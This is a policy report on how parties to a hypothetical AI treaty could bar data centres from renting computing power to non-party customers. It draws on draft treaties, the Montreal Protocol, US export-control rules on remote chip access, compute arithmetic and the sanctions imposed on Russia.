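# Restricting Cross-Border Cloud Compute Services to States Outside an AI Agreement

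## What the restriction would do and how computing power is rented

Under a restriction on cross-border cloud compute, states that have joined an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) would stop data centres in their territory from renting computing power to customers from states outside the agreement. Cloud compute is computing power that a customer rents in someone else's data centre and uses over a network. AI developers need computing power for training, which produces a model, and for inference, which runs a finished one. The restriction would prevent outside customers from training or running advanced models by renting hardware that they are not allowed to buy.

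In this report, an AI agreement is a treaty in which states accept common limits or safeguards on advanced AI. States bound by the treaty are parties, and all other states are non-parties. A non-party customer is a person or firm that the restriction treats as belonging to a non-party, based on location, headquarters or ownership.

No such agreement exists. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI). Trump has also declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Days before the summit, the United States and nine partners, including Japan,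 India and the United Arab Emirates, signed the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration separates members from outsiders, but it deals with the security of AI supply chains, including joint work against theft and smuggling, rather than what members may build, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The closest measure in force is by a single state. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to curb China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

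### What parties would want from it

An AI agreement could be strict or mild. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a strict one, drafted for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that works on extreme risks from AI. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers), with exceptions for uses such as medical technology. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspectors. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a milder arrangement, in which an international organisation would certify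 states whose regulators enforce common minimum standards, and certified states would allow free trade in AI products and inputs only with other certified states.

Under either design, developers in a state outside the agreement face no treaty limit at home. If the parties refuse to sell them chips, they can rent computing power abroad instead, which also spares them the purchase price. Scher and colleagues estimated that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would have cost around $31 million, not including a building or electricity. A customer can rent 1,000 for just a month. What the customer may do with them depends on the law of the party where the chips are located. If that party's limits bind only its own companies, a foreign customer could run a job there that a local firm may not.

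Denying cloud services at least closes a loophole in the chip ban. Parties would also hope to slow development outside their safeguards. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that a US–Chinese agreement without enforcement elsewhere would hold until the next closest developer caught up, probably within a couple of years. Any time an outsider spends looking for chips adds to that margin. How much it adds depends on what else the outsider can get, from its own factories or from other non-parties, which treaty drafters can only guess at.

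The remaining aim is to give states a reason to join. Trager and colleagues' whole scheme relies on the threat of losing AI markets in participating states to bring governments in and keep them compliant. This incentive works only if states that join then get access. But a footnote says that certification would probably be necessary, though not sufficient, for the export of AI supply-chain technology, because existing export restrictions also depend on other factors. A government that expects to remain cut off for geopolitical reasons has little to gain by signing.

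These aims require restrictions of different breadth. To slow dangerous development, parties only need to refuse large training jobs and perhaps some uses of finished models. To make membership attractive, they would do better to refuse ordinary commercial computing too, but that would harm hospitals, banks and universities that have nothing to do with advanced AI and little say over their government's treaty policy.

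### The Montreal Protocol as a model

The usual precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its Article 4 governs trade with non-parties. The current text, published in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 4*, requires each party to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties (paragraph 1 and its later additions) and exports to them (paragraph 2 and its additions). The original paragraph 2, also given in *Article 4*, banned exports to non-parties only by parties "operating under paragraph 1 of Article 5", which are developing countries. Paragraph 3 extends the import ban to listed products that contain the substances. Paragraph 4 required the parties to determine whether they could feasibly extend it to products made with the substances but not containing them, a category clearly similar to software built with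 a forbidden model.

Paragraphs 5 and 6 matter most for cloud compute because they cover more than the goods themselves. Under paragraph 5, each party undertakes "to the fullest practicable extent to discourage" the export to non-parties of technology for producing and using the controlled substances. Under paragraph 6, it must refrain from providing "new subsidies, aid, credits, guarantees or insurance programmes" for exports that would help non-parties produce them. The negotiators therefore saw that an outsider can obtain a capability without importing the finished good. But paragraph 5 requires only effort, and paragraph 6 covers only support that a party itself provides. A ban on renting compute would go further than either paragraph by requiring governments to order private firms to refuse a service to foreigners.

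The exceptions are easier to apply to AI. Under paragraph 7, paragraphs 5 and 6 do not cover technology that cuts emissions or promotes substitutes, and an AI agreement might similarly exempt safety research. Paragraph 8 lets the parties permit trade with a non-party if their meeting finds that the state fully complies with the control measures and has submitted data to prove it. Paragraph 9 defines non-party status separately for each substance, so a state that has accepted the controls on one chemical but not another is a non-party only for the second. Under a similar rule for AI, a state that accepted limits on training but rejected limits on inference would lose access only to computing services for inference.

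### Outsiders' compute in the published proposals

Draft treaties on AI are few and recent. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed text for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, drawing on principles from the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Renting computing power to states outside an agreement has received much less attention than selling it to them.

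Trager and colleagues propose that participating states refrain from exporting "AI inputs, models, and products" to states without a certificate. Their discussion of exports does not mention rented computing power, and their usual example of an input is specialised hardware. They address rental separately, suggesting that states license data centres above a certain size, for example 1,000 data-centre-quality chips, and forbid the operators to give computing power to unlicensed AI firms or for unlicensed projects. Access would therefore depend on the licence rather than the customer's country. In practice this might exclude much the same customers as a country-based rule, since a developer in a state without a licensing regime would have no licence from home. It would not exclude them if a certified state's regulator were willing to license foreign firms, and the proposal leaves room for that.

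Article VI, paragraph 4(c), of the draft by Scher and colleagues sets a presumption of denial for sales and transfers of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties. In their commentary, they concede that this does not by itself stop non-parties from remotely using chips in party states. They argue that this gap is tolerable because the coalition would monitor those chips, so nobody could use them for a forbidden training run unnoticed. They add that parties could go further "if need be" and ban remote access by non-parties, or access to AI models over the internet.

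Other parts of the draft do not fully fit with that. Under Article I, only parties may "own or operate" AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and a tenant who runs a job on a rented machine arguably operates it. Article VIII, paragraph 4, forbids parties to assist prohibited research, including by hosting or by providing controlled chips. The commentary gives the example of a company in one jurisdiction whose employee in another remotely operates chips in a third. Renting to an outsider would therefore already be a breach, at least for prohibited research.

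People disagree about whether a party should refuse customers from outside the agreement or admit and monitor them. The argument for admitting them is that inspectors can observe a foreign developer who trains on monitored chips, but lose sight of the developer once a refusal has driven it to hardware at home. But monitoring has limits. Scher and colleagues point out that checking whether someone is creating a new model is much easier than checking that nobody is using an existing one for dangerous work. A non-party can also rent abroad for its everyday computing and use its own chips for training that no inspector will see, which monitoring the rented machines does nothing to prevent. And a state that can rent freely from outside has less reason to join.

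If an agreement puts inspectors on site, as the Scher draft does, the safety case for refusing customers by nationality is fairly weak, and the main reasons to refuse them are displacement and the incentive to join. Refusal would matter more under an agreement that relied on national regulators and paperwork, because a party could not be confident of noticing what a foreign tenant was doing.

### One rental, from chip maker to end user

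Take an invented case: a developer in a non-party wants 1,000 H100s for thirty days.

The H100 is a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that does most AI computation. TSMC makes it in Taiwan for Nvidia, which designs the vast majority of AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, TSMC has around 90 per cent of the market for the most advanced logic chips. Two or three companies dominate the market for the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. China's domestic supply chain is still emerging. A treaty body would therefore have few firms to watch at the chip production stage.

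Further along the supply chain there are more firms, and their roles overlap. A manufacturer builds the chips into servers, commonly eight to a machine, so the order comes to 125 servers. A data-centre owner supplies the building, power, cooling and network lines. It may rent a hall to another company and never deal with the people whose programs run there. The cloud operator owns or leases the servers, runs the software that assigns them to customers, and sends the bills. The largest cloud companies do all of this themselves and also design some of their own chips, while smaller ones may rent the hall and borrow to buy the servers.

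A reseller may operate between the cloud operator and the customer, renting a block of capacity from one provider and renting it out in smaller pieces. Resellers exist for ordinary commercial reasons, such as getting volume discounts, dealing in local currency and offering support in the local language. They complicate a restriction because the operator's account is in the reseller's name, and the operator may know nothing about the company using the capacity.

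The customer, our developer, logs in from its home country, uploads its code and data, and starts the run on servers that stay where they are. After thirty days it downloads the model's weights, the numbers set by training, and closes the account. It might then build a product on the model for end users who don't know the data centre exists. Trager and colleagues observe that running an advanced model takes much less computing power than creating one, so the developer may well be able to run the model on modest hardware at home. If a party learns the customer's identity only after the download, it is too late to refuse the computing power used for training.

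### Three services under one name

The developer in this example rented raw capacity, which the industry calls infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The customer gets machines and installs whatever software it likes. The provider can measure how many chips are busy, how much power they draw and how much data moves in and out, but it does not need to read the customer's code, and the customer may encrypt its files. Renting raw capacity therefore gives an outsider the most freedom and leaves the provider knowing the least about what the machines are used for.

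With managed training, the provider also supplies the training software and often a model to start from. The customer brings data and chooses settings, and the provider runs the job, so the provider knows that the job is training, which model it changes and roughly how large the job is. Much of this business is fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, which a treaty could easily miss by covering only models built from scratch. Scher and colleagues count fine-tuning as training and set a lower ceiling, 10^23 FLOP, for the further training of models that existed before the agreement. Some managed services let the customer take the resulting weights away, while others keep them on the provider's machines, where the provider can later cut off access.

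Access to a hosted model differs from renting chips. The customer sends a question or a task through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program calls on another, and gets back the output. The customer does not hold the model's weights or choose the chips. All the computation is inference, which the provider runs on a model it controls. If the drafters wrote a ban on renting chips with raw capacity in mind, it would not cover this service, and it would have little effect on an outsider that wants to use an advanced model more than it wants the ability to make one.

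### Units

Total FLOP measures the size of a computation, while FLOP per second measures the speed of hardware. The two are often confused because their names are similar. Providers price rentals by the GPU-hour, which is one GPU for one hour, regardless of what the customer does with it.

The H100 can perform at most about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. Real training jobs do not reach this maximum, because chips wait for data and for one another. At half speed, each chip would perform about 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. The developer in the example rented 1,000 chips for 720 hours, or 720,000 GPU-hours, which makes about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP at that speed. That is somewhat over the ceiling in the Scher draft, and the run would cross it on the twenty-fourth day. Scher et al. give 3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of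 the art in August 2025.

An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a developer who can train at 8-bit precision gets about twice as many operations from each GPU-hour. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training at half the chips' maximum speed when they calculate that 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

US export controls use a measure that allows for this, total processing performance (TPP). It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the operation. The formal definition is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, where MacTOPS counts trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second and the 2 is there because each step contains two operations. For the H100 at 16 bits:

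989.5 × 16 = 15,832

At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same. Scher and colleagues round the 16-bit speed to 989, which gives a TPP of 15,824. Aggregate TPP is the total TPP of a group of chips, about 15.8 million for the developer's 1,000.

TPP measures the chips' processing power but doesn't account for how long a customer uses them. A customer who rented 100 H100s for ten months would have a tenth of the aggregate TPP of one who rented 1,000 for a month, but both would get the same 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

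## Finding a point of control when no goods cross the border

### How a state stops a shipment

Suppose the developer in the invented case had tried to buy its 125 servers instead of renting them. The seller would first classify them. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, keeps a list of controlled items, each with a classification number. Advanced AI chips come under 3A090 and servers that contain them under 4A090. Goods that the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover but the list does not describe are classified as EAR99. A seller who is unsure of the classification can ask BIS to decide.

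The number, the destination, the buyer and the intended use determine whether the seller needs a licence, which officials may refuse or grant with conditions. The seller or its freight agent also files a declaration of the crates' contents, value and recipient. Customs officers can check the declaration against the licence, open the crates, and seize them if something doesn't match. Smugglers do get past these checks by lying about the contents or the buyer, but they still have to move a physical object past officers who have the right to inspect it.

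Very little of this procedure works for a rental. The chips still have a classification number, but the customer is buying time on them, which has none. Nobody files a declaration, because the servers entered the country months or years earlier, quite possibly with a valid licence, and they never leave. Only data crosses the border. It passes through no customs post, and it is usually encrypted, so an officer who intercepted it could hardly tell it from a company's nightly backup. The customer receives the computing power continuously over 720 hours, not at a single moment, and the model is finished once delivery is complete. Officers could seize the servers, but those belong to the provider, and the customer's own property is a file that it has probably copied.

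A state could still use licensing by requiring the provider to get a licence before it opens the account. The state would need a law that requires permission for the service or for the use of the chips.

### What a rental offers that a sale does not

A cloud provider deals with its customer for as long as the rental lasts, whereas a chip seller may never hear from a buyer again. The provider has a contract, a payment record and logs of which machines the customer used, when, and from which network addresses. It can also cut off the service. If a party discovers on the tenth day of the run who the developer in the example really is, it can order the provider to close the account. At the speed assumed earlier, the run would by then have reached about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the ceiling in the Scher draft. If the developer had instead bought the servers and shipped them home, the party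 could only protest and block its next purchase.

Cutting off supply does not necessarily end a training run, however. Developers regularly save copies of a large run in case hardware fails, and a developer who has downloaded the latest copy can resume elsewhere. To prevent this, a party would also have to forbid the provider to release the files, which is close to confiscation and would need its own legal basis. Providers also lose the revenue from every customer they report, which weakens their incentive to enforce the restriction. If a government cuts off foreign customers at short notice, others will rent elsewhere, including customers it had no wish to restrict.

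### Why US law did not treat computing as an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) is the main US statute on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. As the law firm Freshfields explains in *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), it authorises the president to control the "export, re-export, and in-country transfer" of items, meaning commodities, software and technology. Services do not fall into any of these categories.

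In 2009 BIS advised that providing computational capacity is not subject to the EAR, because the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the user. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) summarises BIS's related opinions. BIS also advised in 2009 that when a user exports data produced on rented machines, the provider "would not be the 'exporter'". So if a customer trains a model and downloads it, any export is the customer's. In 2011 BIS advised that because the provider was not the exporter of its users' data, it did not need export licences for foreign technical staff who could see that data. In 2014 it added that letting people use software in the cloud, without downloading it, does not export the software. Latham & Watkins point out that these opinions answered questions about specific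 facts, and that BIS never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. But the industry relied on them. According to the Japanese consultancy TIMEWELL, the 2009 advice meant that a provider did not have to ask for a customer's nationality.

TIMEWELL finds that Japanese law has the same gap as US law. Japan defines "goods" as movable property, but a provider can rent out servers without moving them. Japan's rules on services distinguish storage from software supplied online, so they can cover some software that runs on rented machines but not the machines themselves. Any party whose export law regulates movement is likely to have a similar gap.

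The gap mattered little until the United States began restricting advanced chips in 2022, after which companies built businesses on it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand moved up the ranking of importers of advanced US chips as data centres there served customers in China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, cites reports of Chinese remote access to the equivalent of 670,000 H100 chips. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* calculates that, if the reports are right, this would raise China's total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent.

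### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been trying to close the gap since 2024, when the House of Representatives passed a first version of the Remote Access Security Act that stalled in the Senate. The House passed a new version, H.R. 2683, by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a companion bill, S. 3519, in December 2025.

The House bill adds remote access as a separate category beside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers throughout ECRA, including the parts on licences and penalties, without changing the meaning of "export". Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item under US jurisdiction through a network connection, from somewhere other than where the item is, "on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". The Secretary of Commerce must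 also determine that the use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy. Negligence is a low threshold for a customer that may not know whose chips it is using, although the bill does not change the state of mind required for criminal liability.

The Senate text is narrower. As IAPS describes it, it covers only items on the control list, only infrastructure as a service, and only a "foreign person of concern", meaning the governments of China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran and North Korea, entities located or headquartered in those countries, and persons under their jurisdiction. Some House members seem to have thought they were voting on something similar. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a co-sponsor, told the House that the bill defined remote access as access by persons from those countries, but the text printed in the same record refers to any foreign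 person.

A fixed list of four adversaries would not work for an AI agreement's restriction on non-parties, because the set of non-parties changes whenever a state joins or leaves. The House text leaves the choice of countries to later regulations, so the Commerce Department could in principle adopt the agreement's list. The department would still have to find a serious risk to the United States itself, which might be hard to show for a hospital in a friendly state that had not ratified the agreement.

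The texts also differ on which services they cover. The Senate text covers only infrastructure as a service, so it would miss a developer who trained the same model on the same chips through a managed platform. IAPS recommends adding managed platforms, including services for training and fine-tuning. The House wording appears to extend to software used online, and so perhaps to hosted models, which would give the executive much wider powers than the sponsors discussed on the floor.

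Neither bill has become law. The House bill went to the Senate Banking Committee, and in July 2026 Freshfields thought that Congress might attach the measure to the annual defence bill. A Senate vote to take up the defence bill failed 50 to 46 that month, and debate had still not begun by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Greenberg Traurig, *Defense Readout*, 2026). Unfinished bills lapse then, so unless Congress passes the measure first, its sponsors will have to introduce it a third time.

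### The dispute over BIS's authority

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, which means that it binds at once and BIS takes comments afterwards. Broadly, it requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent (the company at the top of the ownership chain) is in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo.

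BIS therefore regulates the chip, which is plainly an item, and makes the licence depend on the chip's intended use. Export lawyers call this an end-use control. BIS describes it as a "logical extension of existing controls", since the same companies already could not receive the chips. The rule also covers chips that have already been delivered. If a data centre later starts renting to such a company, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, which the operator needs permission to make, even though the servers do not change owner or location.

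In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale questions whether ECRA allows the rule. The rule appears to regulate a service that foreigners provide abroad, contrary to the 2009 advice, and BIS had itself urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed the power. The act's sponsors agreed, and McCormick stated in his office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when someone trains a model by remote access. BIS's change of position damages the legal case for the rule more than McCormick's statement does, because sponsors have an interest in describing a gap as total, and a senator's comment on a bill that has not passed is weak evidence of what an older statute means.

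The authority looks strongest for new shipments. If BIS can block a chip's export to a buyer, it can presumably allow the export on condition that the buyer does not rent the chip to certain customers. Exporters who ship without a licence must now warn recipients that a later switch to the restricted use needs BIS's authorisation, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Such conditions have precedents. US licences for exported supercomputers have sometimes required signed security plans from remote users' sites. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, requires the recipient to screen customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

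The weakest part concerns data centres that were already renting to Chinese firms before the rule appeared. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days, even though they are not exporting anything or changing what they do. WilmerHale observes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would exempt them from. The stated penalty is "future export restrictions", which may matter more in practice than the legal theory, because an operator that needs next year's chips has good reason to comply with a demand it could perhaps defeat in court.

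In its announcement, BIS (2026) described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government over whether to issue the rule.

### Were the earlier rentals already illegal?

BIS also says that an existing rule already covers some remote use. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force since 17 November 2023, extended the chip controls to exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China or Macau. Most of the industry took this to mean a Chinese company's own foreign branches and purchases. BIS now reads it to include a Chinese company that is the "exclusive or primary" remote user of a data centre, using more than half of its total computing power, and tells companies in breach to report themselves.

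Suppose the developer in the example has its headquarters in China. If the 1,000 H100s it uses are in a data centre that has 1,500, it uses two-thirds of the capacity and falls under BIS's reading of the 2023 control. If they are in a data centre that has 10,000, it uses a tenth of the capacity and is not covered, although it gets the same computing power. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes BIS's position as a retroactive ban on renting to China in general. That description seems too broad, given the 50 per cent test, but operators that built a facility around one Chinese tenant are clearly exposed.

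BIS's reading has some merit. A data centre that buys chips to serve a single customer under a long contract is not very different from an agent who buys them on the customer's behalf, and "for an entity" is a natural way to describe either. But the way BIS and everyone else behaved for three years counts against it. The 2023 rule did not expressly mention rented computing. Crowell's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS issued guidance in mid-2026 that the chip controls follow a company's headquarters wherever it operates. BIS added that bona fide data-centre operators acting consistently with the EAR need not stop using the chips on that account. An operator could easily have taken that as reassurance, although the condition "consistent with the EAR" leaves BIS room to argue otherwise. As late as 30 July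 2026, Freshfields was telling clients that US export controls did not generally prohibit such rentals. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "significant but contestable".

Drafters of an AI agreement can avoid this dispute fairly easily by naming rented computing in the text, fixing a start date and giving existing contracts a set period to end. If they use general words such as "transfer" or "assist" and leave each party to decide later that rentals were included, the same dispute will arise in every party's courts.

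### Four points of control

A party that wants to stop a rental can aim at the building, the company, the chips or the money.

| Point of control | Rentals it can reach | Evidence the authorities need |
|---|---|---|
| Location of the data centre | All rentals in the party's territory, whoever owns the provider or made the chips | Who the customer is, from records the party can demand locally |
| Nationality of the provider | Rentals by the party's own companies, at home and abroad | Who controls the provider, plus customer records that may be in another country |
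| Origin of the chips | Rentals abroad on chips made in the party or with its technology | Where the chips went and whom the foreign data centre serves |
| Payment | Rentals paid for through banks under the party's control | Who paid, on whose behalf and for what |

The data center's location is the obvious basis for a treaty rule, since states have the clearest right to regulate what happens on their own soil. Inspectors can visit, courts can compel the provider to produce its logs, and the rule applies whether the chips came from Nvidia or a Chinese designer. Its weakness is that customers can rent compute in a country outside the treaty. The rule therefore depends on wide membership, because a single non-party with cheap electricity and a good supply of chips could serve the other non-parties.

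Rules based on the provider's nationality partly solve that problem because they apply to a party's cloud companies even in non-party territory. But they risk conflict with the host state, which may forbid the provider's local subsidiary to obey a foreign order or hand over customer records. Companies can also respond by transferring the foreign business to a firm that the party does not control. The rules do not cover purely local competitors.

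Chip origin currently has the longest reach. Latham & Watkins explain that US jurisdiction covers US-origin items wherever they are, as well as certain foreign items made with US technology or software. The remote-access rule still applies after someone builds a covered chip into a foreign machine. Nvidia and TSMC are so dominant that few large data centres outside China are entirely beyond US control. But foreign operators hold the evidence and may not want to share it, and the leverage shrinks as other chips improve. The United States also holds almost all of that leverage. If an AI agreement relied on chip origin, Brazil or Kenya could promise to restrict rentals but would have no legal means of doing so beyond what the United States chose to enforce, and the whole restriction would lapse if the United States withdrew.

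Payment is the least precise of the four points of control. Banks already screen transfers against sanctions lists, and a provider that can't get paid will soon close the account. But an invoice for "cloud services" looks the same whether the customer trained a model or ran an online shop, so a bank can screen for the customer's name but hardly for the use. A reseller or a foreign affiliate can also pay in the customer's place, and two companies that owe each other money can offset their debts without a transfer. Payment controls make more sense as a backstop against customers the authorities have already identified.

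Most parties would probably have to combine the first two, with chip controls supplied by the few states that have them.

### The data centres at home

The US rule does not cover data centres in the United States. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* explains that the licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and in-country transfers, and that the EAR define an in-country transfer as a change within a foreign country. Moving a chip from a US warehouse to a data centre in Virginia is therefore none of these. The rule's guidance on customer checks also refers throughout to the "foreign data center".

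If the Chinese developer in the example rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia, it would receive 15.8 million aggregate TPP, which is above the rule's threshold of 12 million. The rule does not cover the same rental in Virginia, although other laws, such as sanctions on a named company, might still prevent it. US authorities can also demand records more easily from a provider in Virginia than from one in Malaysia. But this gap would be hard to defend in an AI agreement, because the United States, the party with the most leverage over everyone else's data centres, would have left its own open to such rentals.

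The gap exists because the controls apply to the movement of chips, so rewording the end-use control would not close it. At least the House version of the Remote Access Security Act would close it, because all items in the United States are subject to US export jurisdiction and the Act's definition requires only that a foreign person be using one from somewhere else. Another party would need a statute that regulates the service itself, regardless of how the chips arrived or who made them. The statute would have to define the service and the customer, require the operator to apply for a licence or refuse the business, let officials demand records and order the service cut off, and protect the operator from being sued for breaking its contract. A party that already licensed large data centres, as Trager and colleagues propose, could write most of this into those data-centre licences.

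### Banning the service itself: the measures against Russia

The European Union and the United States have already passed laws of this kind against Russia. These laws are sanctions, which rest on different legal powers from export controls and do not depend on an item moving.

The EU put its bans in Article 5n of Regulation 833/2014, the main regulation on trade with Russia, and widened them in stages. In October 2022 it prohibited IT consultancy for the Russian government and for organisations established in Russia. In December 2023 it added software for managing enterprises and for industrial design and manufacture, supplied directly or indirectly. The October 2025 sanctions package extended the bans to AI and high-performance computing services, making it the closest existing model for restricting cloud compute. The regulation applies within EU territory, to EU nationals and companies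 wherever they are, and to any business done at least partly in the EU. It therefore combines control by location with control by nationality, and covers services run from data centres in the EU.

It has a gap on the customer's side. A company is "established in Russia" if it is legally set up there, so a Russian firm's subsidiary in a third country is not obviously covered unless it is passing the service on. The US test, based on headquarters and ultimate parent, is stricter on this point.

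In June 2024 the US Treasury prohibited the supply of IT consultancy and design services to any person in Russia, along with IT support and cloud-based services for enterprise-management and design software. The ban took effect that September under an executive order based on the president's emergency economic powers. It covers services supplied from the United States or by a US person anywhere, so it applies to a data centre in Virginia. But it names cloud services for particular kinds of software, and does not clearly cover renting out chips alone for training a model. Emergency powers would let a US president go further without waiting for Congress. However, they require a declared national emergency arising from a foreign threat, which makes them an odd basis for a permanent treaty duty to restrict services to states simply because they have not joined.

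Some providers had restricted service to Russia before the law required it. In March 2022, within weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud stopped accepting new customers in Russia, and Microsoft suspended new sales there. Existing customers mostly kept their accounts. The Russian software distributor Softline then reported that Microsoft would suspend a range of cloud products for Russian organisations from 20 March 2024, the day the EU's grace period for existing software contracts ended. Softline later reported that the suspension had been delayed until the end of the month. The US Treasury's ban was still three months away, so the EU rule was evidently enough to make Microsoft, an American company, act.

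Russian customers had two years of warning and a few weeks of firm notice. Those with ordinary business systems could copy their data and move to domestic providers such as Yandex and VK, though moving cost money and some of the replacement software was worse. It is uncertain how much this slowed them, because they were losing Western suppliers, staff and equipment at the same time. A developer that needed thousands of advanced chips would have had a harder time, since Russian providers could not lawfully import those chips either. This is a reason to expect a ban on cloud compute to affect training more than the bans on Russia affected office software, unless the customer can rent the same chips in a third country.

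## Defining the forbidden service, the amount and the customer

To apply a ban, a cloud provider needs to know which services are covered, how much computing power a customer may use before the ban applies, and which customers count as belonging to a state outside the agreement. These choices affect one another. A limit on each data centre does little good if a customer can rent from ten of them, and a firm could avoid a test based on billing addresses by opening an office in a member state.

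The US remote-access rule defines the forbidden service, the amount and the customer, so it is a useful model. However, the US government wrote it to keep computing power from China and other adversaries, not to enforce a treaty.

### The terms of the US rule

The rule adds § 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations. Under paragraph (a)(1), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a covered item within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it is going to certain data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* describes these as data centres that give or will give access to over 12,000,000 aggregate TPP "to or for" covered companies. Knowledge in US export law includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who suspects the truth is not protected by choosing not to ask.

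The rule covers the advanced chips and servers in categories 3A090 and 4A090, along with related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold on its own (3A090.c). It covers companies that have their headquarters in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent does. D:5 is the US list of 22 countries under an arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

Several sites count as one if a network joins them so that they "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole", a definition quoted in Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The link can be purely digital. An operator therefore can't split a large tenant between two halls and count each half separately.

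The words "to or for" widen the rule considerably. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS explains in the preamble that they apply to a customer from an uncovered country that trains models for a covered company, takes part in training them, or provides models to it.

WilmerHale note that anyone who has the hardware must get a licence for a later change of use, even an operator that had no part in importing it, and that US companies' data centres abroad get no exception. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* explains that BIS can also inform a company that particular items need a licence because of the risk that they will end up in such use. The usual licence exceptions do not apply unless BIS provides otherwise.

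BIS reviews applications case by case, so an applicant knows little about its chances. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now formally repealed, gave more guidance. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS would have presumed approval for many countries up to a national cap and presumed denial for more sensitive ones. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a presumption of denial for chip sales to all non-parties. An AI agreement would need a common presumption for computing services too, because each party would run its own licensing office and a customer refused by one office could apply to another.

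### Which services to cover

The narrowest ban would cover only raw computing capacity. Drafters could define it in one sentence, and providers could apply it without examining customers' workloads. But like the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act, it would not cover managed training.

The US rule counts the covered chips to which a company has access, rather than naming types of service. WilmerHale point out that it never defines "remote access". This approach has some merit, because providers keep renaming and repackaging their products and a list of services would soon be out of date. "Access" also appears to include free access, such as a grant of computing time to a foreign university, which a ban on "renting" would miss.

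Counting access is simple only when a customer reserves particular machines. Suppose a company's jobs on a managed training service occupy 2,000 H100s for seven days in every thirty. At peak, the company has access to about 31.7 million aggregate TPP, well over the threshold. On average, it has access to 7.4 million, well below it. The rule's wording suggests that the peak counts, but an operator with a valuable customer would argue for the average. Access to hosted models is even harder to count, because many customers share the same chips and each request occupies them only briefly. To limit that access, a treaty needs a separate measure for it.

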